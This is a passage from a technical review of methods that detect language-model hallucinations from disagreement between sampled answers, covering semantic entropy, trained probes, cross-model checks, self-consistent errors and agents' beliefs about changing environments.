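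In a smaller test, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. The researchers labelled 150 claims from the biographies as true or false. The discrete version of semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. But once each method had discarded the 20% of claims it scored as most likely to be false, the claims P(True) kept were slightly more accurate than those semantic entropy kept.

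Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address consistent errors caused by wrong training data, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. Their tests counted every wrong answer, so they regard the AUROC as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a principal kind of error, because embedding regression can learn to detect errors of any kind and still did worse than their method. This argument depends on how well the regression was trained, and it had only 400 training questions per dataset. Probes with much more training data have since done far better.

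### Newer models and simpler scores

The main result has held up. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reran the method on the same five question sets with Google's Gemma-7B and found an average AUROC of 0.79. The method's AUROC advantage over entropy that ignores meaning was 0.16 on BioASQ but less than 0.01 on SVAMP and NQ-Open.

With newer models, a simpler score, length-normalised entropy over wordings, sometimes beats semantic entropy. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) tested seven models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families. On one question set, the simpler score did better for every model (0.86 to 0.90, against 0.82 to 0.85 for semantic entropy). On another, semantic entropy did better for every model, and on a third it scored only 0.56 to 0.71. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that which score did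 better depended on the questions. Grouping answers by meaning probably helps most when the right answer can be worded in many ways. When answers are short, grouping helps little, and errors in grouping can outweigh the benefit.

How well the methods work also depends on the difficulty of the subject. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy was the best single method on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but every method did much worse on a harder set of medical questions.

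Token probabilities and sampled meanings catch partly different errors, so *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) combines them, but errors that a model confidently repeats remain hard to detect. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an extreme disagreement between the two measures. A model with half a billion parameters answered "D" to a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of zero, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. These results can't come from the same distribution, because a token with probability near 1 would appear in almost every sample. The two measurements probably used different settings, so it's unclear how much the example shows.

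### Probes with more training data

The strongest competitors are now probes trained on large sets of labelled errors. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label names, dates, citations and similar details in long answers as supported or not. They trained probes on about 25,000 labelled texts to predict these labels from the probed model's hidden state at each token. A second version also adds a small number of trainable weights to the probed model.

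On long factual answers by Llama-3.3-70B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.87 for the simple probe and 0.90 for the second version. On long medical answers, which were not in the training data, the AUROCs were 0.60, 0.87 and 0.91. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported details, the best probe caught 72% of the fabricated details in the factual answers, while semantic entropy caught 39%.

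The probes' advantage was less consistent for short answers. On TriviaQA, the simple probe scored 0.95 and semantic entropy 0.81 for the 70B model, but the scores were 0.92 and 0.91 for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes had also been trained on other TriviaQA questions. On competition maths problems, which were not in the probes' training data, the two methods scored the same for Llama-3.1-8B.

Probes need labels and access to a model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. A human annotator who checked a sample of 50 of Claude's labels agreed with only 84% of them. Probes still take much less compute to run than sampling.

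### Other languages

A model may answer a factual question correctly in one language and incorrectly in another. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Llama-70B correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County in English and German, but gave two different wrong answers in Hindi and Bengali. Probes on the models' internals outperformed semantic entropy and the n-gram version of SelfCheckGPT in all five languages.

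On questions about capitals, average accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but detection worsened much less. Accuracy fell by about five times as much as AUROC changed for semantic entropy, and about six times as much as it changed for SelfCheckGPT. This makes sense if the models mostly guess when they don't know the Bengali answer.

Sampling has a clear advantage here because it needs no training examples in each language. When Datta and colleagues trained a probe on English and applied it to the same kind of question in other languages, its average AUROC fell by more than 19% in German and 34% in Urdu. Training on all five languages together removed most of the loss.

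### Reasoning models and stated confidence

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, so a single run can consider several answers and discard most of them. This may change what repeated sampling can reveal. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. They compared the agreement score, the stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer, and the plain average of these two scores. The table gives the mean AUROC over models and tasks.

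| Score | Samples | Maths | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Stated confidence was better on average than agreement at every sample size, and combining the two signals with two samples beat either one alone with eight. Combining them probably helps partly because agreement between two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, so most pairs of questions tie, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Del and colleagues also found that agreement was weaker when gpt-oss-20b reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, even with the same total number of tokens. On GSM8K, Qwen3's agreement score reached only 0.60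 with eight samples.

Agreement was better on law questions and on problems from the AIME, a hard maths competition, though the AIME set had only 60 problems. The researchers chose mid-sized open models to limit the cost of sampling them many times, so the ranking may differ for the largest commercial models.

Stated confidence has become more competitive with other methods since 2024. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True), a related score, improved with model size and might become more competitive. Del and colleagues tested a judge by having the same model reread its reasoning and rate the answer. The best of three judging prompts did only about as well as asking for a confidence score along with the answer. The judge also needs a second long pass, and that compute could be used to generate a second sample instead.

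Results are less clear for very small models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Asking the model to evaluate itself worked best, with an AUROC of 0.69, followed by self-consistency at 0.64. Semantic entropy and a judge model tended to give correct answers more suspicious scores than wrong ones. This may not be a failure of the methods themselves, because the results pool three subject areas whose error rates differed by a factor of up to 37. A method that gives generally high scores in an area with few errors can appear to rank answers the wrong way round in the pooled data, even if it works within each area.

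### How researchers mark the answers

AUROC depends on how answers are labeled right or wrong. Many studies have labeled them with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. When *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced ROUGE with a judge model that agreed better with humans, many detectors lost much of their apparent accuracy. eRank, for example, dropped by 31% and 36% in two comparisons, while semantic entropy was relatively stable.

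Some marking schemes also favour methods based on disagreement. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, sampled 20 answers per question and counted the question as safe only if at least 18 passed a ROUGE threshold. A question with 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones therefore counts as a hallucination, and its samples necessarily disagree. Even with this advantage, individual scores performed very differently across models and question sets, so Li and colleagues recommend combining several.

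### What the tests have in common

Nearly all these experiments share four conditions:

- Each question has a fixed answer. The capital of Irion County doesn't change between the first sample and the tenth, or because the model answered.
- The question is self-contained. The model works from the question and what it learned in training, with no record of earlier actions and observations to interpret.
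- The researchers have a correctness label, from a reference answer, an annotator or a web search, so they can check whether the score works before anyone relies on it.
- Many of the errors are confabulations, which vary between samples.

The last condition has a large effect on the scores because AUROC averages over all wrong answers and so depends on the mix of errors in the test. Suppose semantic entropy ranks confabulations above right answers 95% of the time. Wrong answers that the model gives in every sample can at best tie with right ones, for an AUROC of 0.5. If 60% of the errors are confabulations, the overall AUROC is at most 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. If only 20% are, it is at most 0.59, even though the method detects confabulations equally well in both cases. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

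## Why do some wrong answers come back in every sample?

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. The agreement score and semantic entropy depend only on how the samples divide into groups, not on which answer each group contains. A wrong answer repeated in every sample therefore gets an agreement score of 1.0 and an entropy of zero, just as a correct one would, and any threshold that flags the wrong answer also flags the correct one. SelfCheckGPT has the same problem because it only compares the answers with one another.

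This limits how far a threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 of them correctly, and its samples are unanimous for 630 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the unanimous answers cuts the error rate from 30% to 8.7% (60 of 690), and no stricter threshold exists. A labelled test set would show that about 9% of unanimous answers are wrong, but not which ones. Drawing more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives the wrong answer with probability 0.999, a hundred samples will all agree about 90% of the time. Separating these errors from correct answers requires other information, such as the model's internal activations or a second model's answer.

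### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) named these cases self-consistent errors and counted them. For each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent only if an NLI model classified every sample as having the same meaning as the greedy answer. Some less stable errors also pass this test. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time will pass about 46% of the time, and some errors that appear in every sample at temperature 0.5 would give way to varied answers at temperature 1.

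The count covered nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of errors as models grow, which lowers the AUROC of any score based on disagreement between samples. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

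Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, found that Llama-3-8B, a small model, gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12% of its wrong answers on SQuAD. That figure would presumably be higher if it included wrong answers whose samples differed only in wording.

To compare detection methods, Tan and colleagues built two test sets for each model, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors all varied. The two sets matched in number of errors and in number of right answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. The last row adds a second model.

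| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Across four models and both question sets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost from the definition of a self-consistent error. The researchers selected these errors for having no disagreement but did not select the right answers that way, so some right answers looked less certain than the errors. Methods that don't use samples also got worse, which is more informative. Even the probe, which had labelled examples and access to the model's activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. The activations still carry some sign of a self-consistent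 error, but a weaker one than for varying errors.

### Misconceptions in the training data

If many training texts repeat a falsehood, a model should learn it the same way it learns a fact and give it just as consistently. Tan and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause, along with biases from later training, but tested neither. The low AUROC on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, is consistent with the first cause.

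But a popular misconception doesn't always produce unanimous answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked a model ten times what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride. Some samples gave the popular misquotation "The British are coming!" and others the historical "The Regulars are coming out". The answers presumably varied because the training data contained both the myth and its correction. A model is more likely to repeat a myth in every sample when few texts correct it.

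Some evidence also suggests that shared misconceptions are not the main cause. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Both developers train their models on large amounts of web text, so widespread myths should affect both models. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama model is five times larger and may be more accurate. The 9.6% figure also excludes errors that Llama made in most but not all samples.

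Whatever the cause, the small overlap means that a second model can help. Tan and colleagues give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's hidden state. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (verifier's probe),

with λ chosen on held-out data. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, the first model's probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a Llama verifier with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.879. But the large verifier's probe reached 0.874 on its own. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best λ was 1, which ignores the first model's activations entirely. Much of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge, in which case it might be better to ask the larger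 model the question in the first place. The method takes only one pass through the verifier, but it needs labelled answers and access to the internals of the models it probes.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses only the text of the answers. The method starts with a disagreement score, the average dissimilarity between pairs of the model's own answers, and then calculates the average dissimilarity between its answers and those of other models. Subtracting the first number from the second gives how far the models differ beyond the first model's own variation. If one model always answers "left" and another always answers "right", the first number is 0 and the second is 1. At least one of the models must be wrong, but the score doesn't show which.

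One study compared ten samples from one model with two samples from each of five models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The cross-model score raised the average AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The cross-model score helped most when a model's own samples largely agreed. Among the 5% of answers with the least disagreement within a model, wrong answers differed more from other models' answers than right ones did.

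The gain on TruthfulQA was small. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several acceptable answers, on which models can differ without being wrong. Misconceptions shared by the models would also reduce the gain, and the researchers warn that the method can fail when models have similar training data. The method needs no more samples than measuring disagreement within one model, but it requires running several models of comparable ability.

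### Prompts that mislead every sample

Repeated sampling varies the random draws but keeps the prompt fixed, so a misleading prompt can push every sample towards the same error. An agent's samples also share its history, so one outdated observation there could cause the same error in all of them.

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, showed that an irrelevant introduction can make a model confidently wrong about something it knows. They found questions that a model answered correctly under greedy decoding and in all five samples at temperature 0.5. When they put one of two introductions before these questions, the model got some of them wrong. In one introduction, the user asks for help with a school project in a childlike tone. In the other, a student called Alice quizzes Bob, who only needs to pass a test.

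The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between the two most probable tokens, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. The same questions tended to produce confident errors under both introductions. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by token probability, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27% (cases in both sets as a share of cases in either), compared with 3.6% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size.

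These confident errors did not necessarily appear in every sample, so only some would meet Tan and colleagues' definition. In the Alice and Bob story, the model may answer badly because it is imitating a mediocre student, but the childlike introduction gives it no such reason. In both cases the model had answered correctly six times out of six when given a plainer prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the error.

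Rewording the prompt may undo errors of this kind. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, took questions that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 3 12B got wrong and tried paraphrases, different instructions and different decoding settings. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the wrong answers came right under at least one variant, and 36% remained confidently wrong under all of them. In the other 2% of cases the model was never right but sometimes admitted uncertainty. (Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.)

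The 62% overstates how well rephrasing works against self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues didn't require the original error to recur in every sample, so their total includes errors that ordinary sampling would have exposed. Even among recoverable questions, the median share of correct answers over 30 paraphrases was only 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so a vote over the paraphrases would often return a wrong answer again. Rephrasing is more useful as a warning, because the answers vary across paraphrases. It requires about ten extra runs per question, plus the work of writing paraphrases and checking that they neither change the meaning nor give away the answer.

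Kim and colleagues removed most persistent errors by adding an instruction to the prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of persistent errors fell from 36% to 4%, and the share of cases in which the model admitted uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. The remaining persistent errors were harder to detect, with uncertainty-based detectors missing half of them, up from about a third before the change.

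Right answers can also change when someone rewords the question. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found inconsistency of over 50% across prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. They conclude that detection methods detect consistency rather than correctness. An answer that stays the same after rewording can also be wrong. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models applying concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. This result compares models, not individual answers, so it doesn't show that a consistent answer is more likely to be wrong. But it is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

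The order of multiple-choice options can also lead a model to repeat a wrong answer across samples. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options cut the accuracy of majority answers from 50% to 29%. Some of the samples had evidently agreed because the model favored a position in the list, whichever option was there. Shuffling the options between samples would reveal this with almost no extra work.

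### Reasoning before the answer

Self-consistency relies on the hypothesis that mistaken lines of reasoning lead to different answers. Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike, using two Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off without changing the weights, so differences in training can't explain any difference between the two modes. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five sets, eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off.

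The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For example, if three of four wrong samples are "left" and one is "neither", C is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5. If all four were "left", C would be 1.

Reasoning raised the average C in all ten comparisons (two model sizes and five problem sets). For the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 maths problems, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51, while the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so C may have risen because the problems it still got wrong were ones where a particular mistake is especially likely. To check this, Althoubi looked only at problems where the model produced at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning.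 C still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

Reasoning made the remaining errors harder to detect by disagreement, but the practical effect was small because it also prevented many errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The agreement score still ranked answers well, though slightly less well than without reasoning. For the smaller model, the score's AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four sets, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without.

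### Preference training

Developers usually start with a base model trained to predict text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate example answers. Preference training, often done with direct preference optimization (DPO), then raises the probability of answers that raters preferred and lowers the probability of those they rejected. If this training concentrates probability on one kind of answer, samples will disagree less, whether or not that answer is true.

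Liu looked for this effect by comparing models at different stages. Each model answered each of 200 TruthfulQA questions ten times at temperature 1. The program grouped answers that shared enough pairs of adjacent characters.

| Model and stage | Questions with one group | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, after all later training | 28.5% | 3.58 |
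| Mistral-7B, base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B, plus DPO (Zephyr) | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning (Tulu 3) | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plus DPO and reinforcement learning (Tulu 3) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The Qwen result is striking, but it doesn't show whether preference training or supervised fine-tuning was responsible, because Qwen's developers haven't released a version from between the two stages. The stages can be compared in the other two series, where the effects are much smaller. Liu attributes the narrowing mainly to DPO because the share of single-group questions in the Zephyr series rose from 1.5% to 4.0%. But that is a change from three questions to eight, and the average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In the Tulu 3 series,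 the average rose again in the last stage, so preference training made the answers slightly more varied. Mistral's own instruction-tuned 7B model had one group on only 1.0% of questions, the same as the Qwen base model. Later training can therefore narrow a model's answers a great deal, but how much depends on the recipe.

The size of the effect also depends on how answers are grouped and how long they can be. When Liu grouped the answers to the same 200 questions with entailment models, the usual method for semantic entropy, only 6% to 9% of questions had a single group, compared with 28.5% for character overlap. Entailment models often separate paraphrases, so the true figure probably lies between these. On 50 questions, the share with a single group fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 tokens to 200. Some of the difference between base and later models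 may therefore reflect wording rather than belief.

Answers that all fall into a single group are not necessarily wrong, either. Asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a model correctly answered ten times that they pass through the body harmlessly. Training can make a model state known facts more consistently without harming error detection, but detection suffers if wrong answers become equally consistent. Simhi and colleagues found some evidence that training has this effect on wrong answers. About 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

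Raising the temperature restores only part of the lost variety. In a small test with five samples per question, the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. On single-group questions, the entropy of the model's individual tokens was slightly more informative than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.5. This gain is modest, like that from Semantic Energy. Token entropy needs only one run of the model, but it requires access to token probabilities.

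Li and colleagues instead retrain the model to give more varied answers. In one version, they have a language model reword the known answer to each question in several ways, then fine-tune on all the wordings. In a second version, they use DPO to make the model more likely to produce a list of varied wordings than a list of near-copies. All the wordings mean the same thing, so nothing directly trains the model to change its answers. But semantic entropy rose more on questions the model got wrong than on those it got right. This may be because varying the wording also makes other answers more likely to appear, and there are more of these when the model hasn't learned the correct one.

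Fine-tuning on varied wordings reduced the share of wrong answers that passed a threshold set to accept 80% of right answers. On NQ-Open the share fell from 33.7% to 19.0%, and on SQuAD it fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Part of this gain may come from fine-tuning itself rather than from the variety. For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Open, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.745, and the best diversity method reached only 0.752. On TriviaQA, however, ordinary fine-tuning did not improve this model's AUROC, while the DPO version of the diversity training raised it from 0.78 to 0.82.

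Retraining can also make the answers worse. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on varied wordings lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 69% to 61%, while the DPO version left it unchanged. Both versions require access to the model's weights and a set of questions with known answers. Li and colleagues also found that the semantic entropy of a fine-tuned copy could predict errors in the original model's answers. A developer could keep the original model for answering and use the copy only to check it, but would have to run both models.

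## What changes when the belief is about an environment instead of a fixed fact?

In the factual tests, each question had a fixed answer, made sense on its own and came with a label. Questions about an agent's environment often meet none of these conditions. A door may close between one question and the next, the answer depends on what the agent has already done, and the evidence may leave several answers open. Most existing methods assume a static system that gets no new information after the prompt, as Oh and colleagues point out, but an agent gets new information at almost every step.

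### A change that leaves no trace

Suppose a room has a red lever and a blue lever. The agent has pulled the red one five times, and the door opened each time. When we ask which lever opens the door, all ten sampled answers name the red one. Someone then rewires the levers, unseen by the agent, so that only the blue one works. We ask again before the agent tries either lever again, and all ten answers still name the red one. The agreement score is 1.0 and the semantic entropy is zero both times, but the answer is correct only the first time.

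Disagreement between samples cannot detect such a change. Each sample comes from the distribution P(answer | history, question), which is unchanged because the rewiring did not alter the model, the history or the question. Any score computed from the samples therefore has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling the rewired environment from the original, whatever the temperature or the number of samples. Stated confidence and probes on hidden states fail for the same reason. A second model can expose some self-consistent errors about facts, but it can't help here if it reads the same history. The argument also applies to changes in the state, such as the door swinging shut while the agent is looking away.

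Facts can also go out of date, as when a country moves its capital, but most test labels stay valid for years. In an environment, a score threshold can become misleading within one run. Suppose tests in unchanged rooms show that 95% of unanimous answers are right. Someone then swaps the levers in a quarter of the rooms without the agent knowing. The answers are still 95% right in the other rooms but only 5% right in the swapped ones, so overall accuracy falls to 72.5% while the scores stay the same.

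An agent can account for changes it doesn't observe. Suppose it knows that the levers have a 5% chance of swapping roles each minute. Ten minutes after it last saw the red lever work, the probability that the red lever still works is (1 + 0.9¹⁰)/2 = 0.67. Its samples should then split about two to one, with an entropy of 0.63 nats. This disagreement shows that the agent's information is old, which is a good reason to pull a lever and check. But the disagreement is just as high in rooms where the levers haven't swapped.

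Once the agent pulls the red lever and the door stays shut, the failure enters its history, and the distribution of its sampled answers can change. Experiments are needed to determine whether it changes enough to be a useful warning.

### One history behind every sample

A mistake in the shared history can bias every sample, and often the agent wrote the mistake itself. Suppose the agent has pulled the left lever and heard a click. In six of ten samples it concludes that the door opened, and in four that it didn't, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. The agent continues from one of the six and writes "The left lever opened the door" into its history. If 95% of later samples agree with this note, the entropy falls to 0.20, although the agent has learned nothing new. If it had continued from one of the other four, it might now be just as sure that the door is shut. Most of the uncertainty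 now appears as differences between runs, so sampling within one run misses it.

It therefore helps to draw the samples before the agent records a conclusion, or to ask the question again with the agent's own notes removed from the history. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model defended a false claim it had just made, even when it could recognise the claim as false in isolation. Removing the notes can also remove sound reasoning, though, and it doesn't correct a false observation, such as a faulty sensor reading. Repeating the whole run gives each sample its own history, but Lin and colleagues note that this takes more computation as tasks get longer and mixes the model's uncertainty with randomness in the environment.

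Mistakes last longer when an agent carries notes from one task to the next. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, gets several timeouts and stores the conclusion that the service has failed. A temporary limit on requests would also explain the timeouts, but the memory no longer contains that possibility. The agent then avoids the service, so it never makes the call that could prove the note wrong.

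Their remedy, BeliefMem, stores several candidate conclusions, each with its own probability. When an observation supports a candidate with strength Δ, its probability rises from p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a limit of 0.99. An observation that supports a rival reduces it to 0.25. When the agent looks up the topic, it sees all the candidates and their probabilities, which gives later samples a reason to differ. BeliefMem had the best average results of the memory methods tested on a set of questions about long conversations and a set of household tasks in a text environment. Those results measure performance on the tasks, so they don't show whether disagreement became a better warning.

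The update formula also treats every observation as independent evidence. If the belief "the left lever opens the door" starts at 0.6 and each click supports it with strength 0.3, four clicks raise it to 0.90. But if the lever is loose and clicks whenever anyone moves it, the fourth click adds no evidence beyond the first.

### When the right belief is spread out

Suppose an agent knows that a key is in one of three drawers but has no evidence about which one. The right belief gives each drawer a probability of 1/3. Its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the highest possible for three answers. Another agent with the same information gives the drawers probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. This belief is worse, but its entropy is only 0.64 nats, so it counts as more reliable when measured by semantic entropy.

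Cross-entropy shows how much worse. Let p be the distribution that the evidence supports and q the agent's belief. Then

CE(p, q) = −Σ p ln q = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The cross-entropy is the agent's average surprise on learning where the key is. H(p) is the entropy of p, which is the surprise that even the best belief cannot avoid. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q), is the extra surprise from believing q instead of p, and is zero only if the two are the same. For the lopsided belief, the formula gives

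1.61 = 1.10 + 0.51.

For the even belief, the divergence is zero and the total is 1.10. Semantic entropy estimates the entropy of q, which is 0.64 here and is not one of the terms on the right.

Each agent will find the key in the first drawer it opens about a third of the time. Unwarranted confidence does harm when a decision depends on it. If someone nearby knows where the key is, the agent with the even belief has good reason to ask, while the more confident agent may not bother.

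A standard factual test would miss this difference. In 300 such rooms, with the key in each drawer 100 times, an agent with the even belief will name the wrong drawer about 200 times. The test will record these as errors, even though the agent's belief was the best possible one in every room. The entropy of that belief is the same in every room, so entropy predicts the errors no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5).

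*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) uses the same decomposition in a chess variant in which players try to guess where the opponent's king is hidden. The beliefs came from a small neural network, not a language model. Their entropy mostly tracked their cross-entropy with the true location, so it was a fair guide to their accuracy. The two measures diverged in some matches against an opponent trained by reinforcement learning. Murphy suggests that this opponent moved in ways the network, which had learned from games between much simpler players, did not predict.

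*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) uses the decomposition to explain why disagreement signals error on factual questions. If only one answer is right, H(p) is zero and the divergence is −ln q(right answer). If there are two possible answers and the belief's entropy is at least 0.50 nats, neither answer can have a probability above about 0.8, so the divergence is at least about 0.22 (−ln 0.8). High entropy therefore guarantees some error. A low-entropy belief about a single question can still be wrong, but a model with low average surprise cannot often be confidently wrong.

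Tomov and colleagues turn this last point into a bound. Let L be the model's average surprise and r the share of questions on which the entropy is below a threshold. If every belief below the threshold gives its top answer a probability of at least γ, then the right answer has at least that probability in a share of these cases no smaller than

1 − L / (−ln(1 − γ) × r).

Suppose an agent always gives the red lever a probability of 0.95, and we set the threshold at 0.50 nats, so that γ is 0.8 and r is 1. If the red lever works in every room, the average surprise L is 0.05 and the bound is 97%. If someone rewires half the rooms without telling the agent, L rises to 1.52 and the bound falls to 5%. The entropy is 0.20 nats in both cases. The guarantee therefore depends on the environment staying much as it was when L was measured.

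When the evidence leaves several answers open, no score computed from q alone can reliably measure the error. The evidence might support exactly q, in which case the divergence is zero. But q must give at least one of the K possible answers a probability of 1/K or less, and if the evidence establishes that answer, the divergence is at least ln K. For example, the belief (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has zero divergence if the key is in the top drawer on eight days out of ten and in each of the other two on one. If the agent has overlooked a note saying that the key is in the bottom drawer, the divergence is 2.30 nats. This argument doesn't cover scores that also use the history, which could tell these cases apart.

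To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues annotated two sets of questions that have several right answers. They estimated the right distribution from how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", this gave 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen. They measured how often a score ranked the belief that diverged more from the right distribution as less certain, where 0.5 is again chance. Across six models, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.57 to 0.67 on the two new sets. On the most ambiguous questions, several scores tended to rank beliefs in the wrong order.

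Wikipedia frequencies are a debatable standard, however. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, yet it diverges greatly from those frequencies. The standard is clearer for the drawers, where the agent's evidence determines the right distribution, which a simulator can reproduce.

### Ambiguous questions

An agent's answers to "Where is the key?" and "Which drawer should you open first?" can both have an entropy of 1.10 nats, even though the agent lacks evidence about the key and any drawer is an acceptable first choice. Oh and colleagues raise the same problem for actions, since high uncertainty at a step can come from ignorance or from having several valid ways to continue.

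*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured how this affects 16 uncertainty scores on five models. It used 539 questions, each written in three versions. The first version has a single right answer. The second, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," accepts any of several answers. The third omits a detail needed to answer, so the right response is to ask for clarification. The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well a score picks out the answers to discard. PRR is 0 for random choice and 1 for a perfect score.

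| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Consistency between samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
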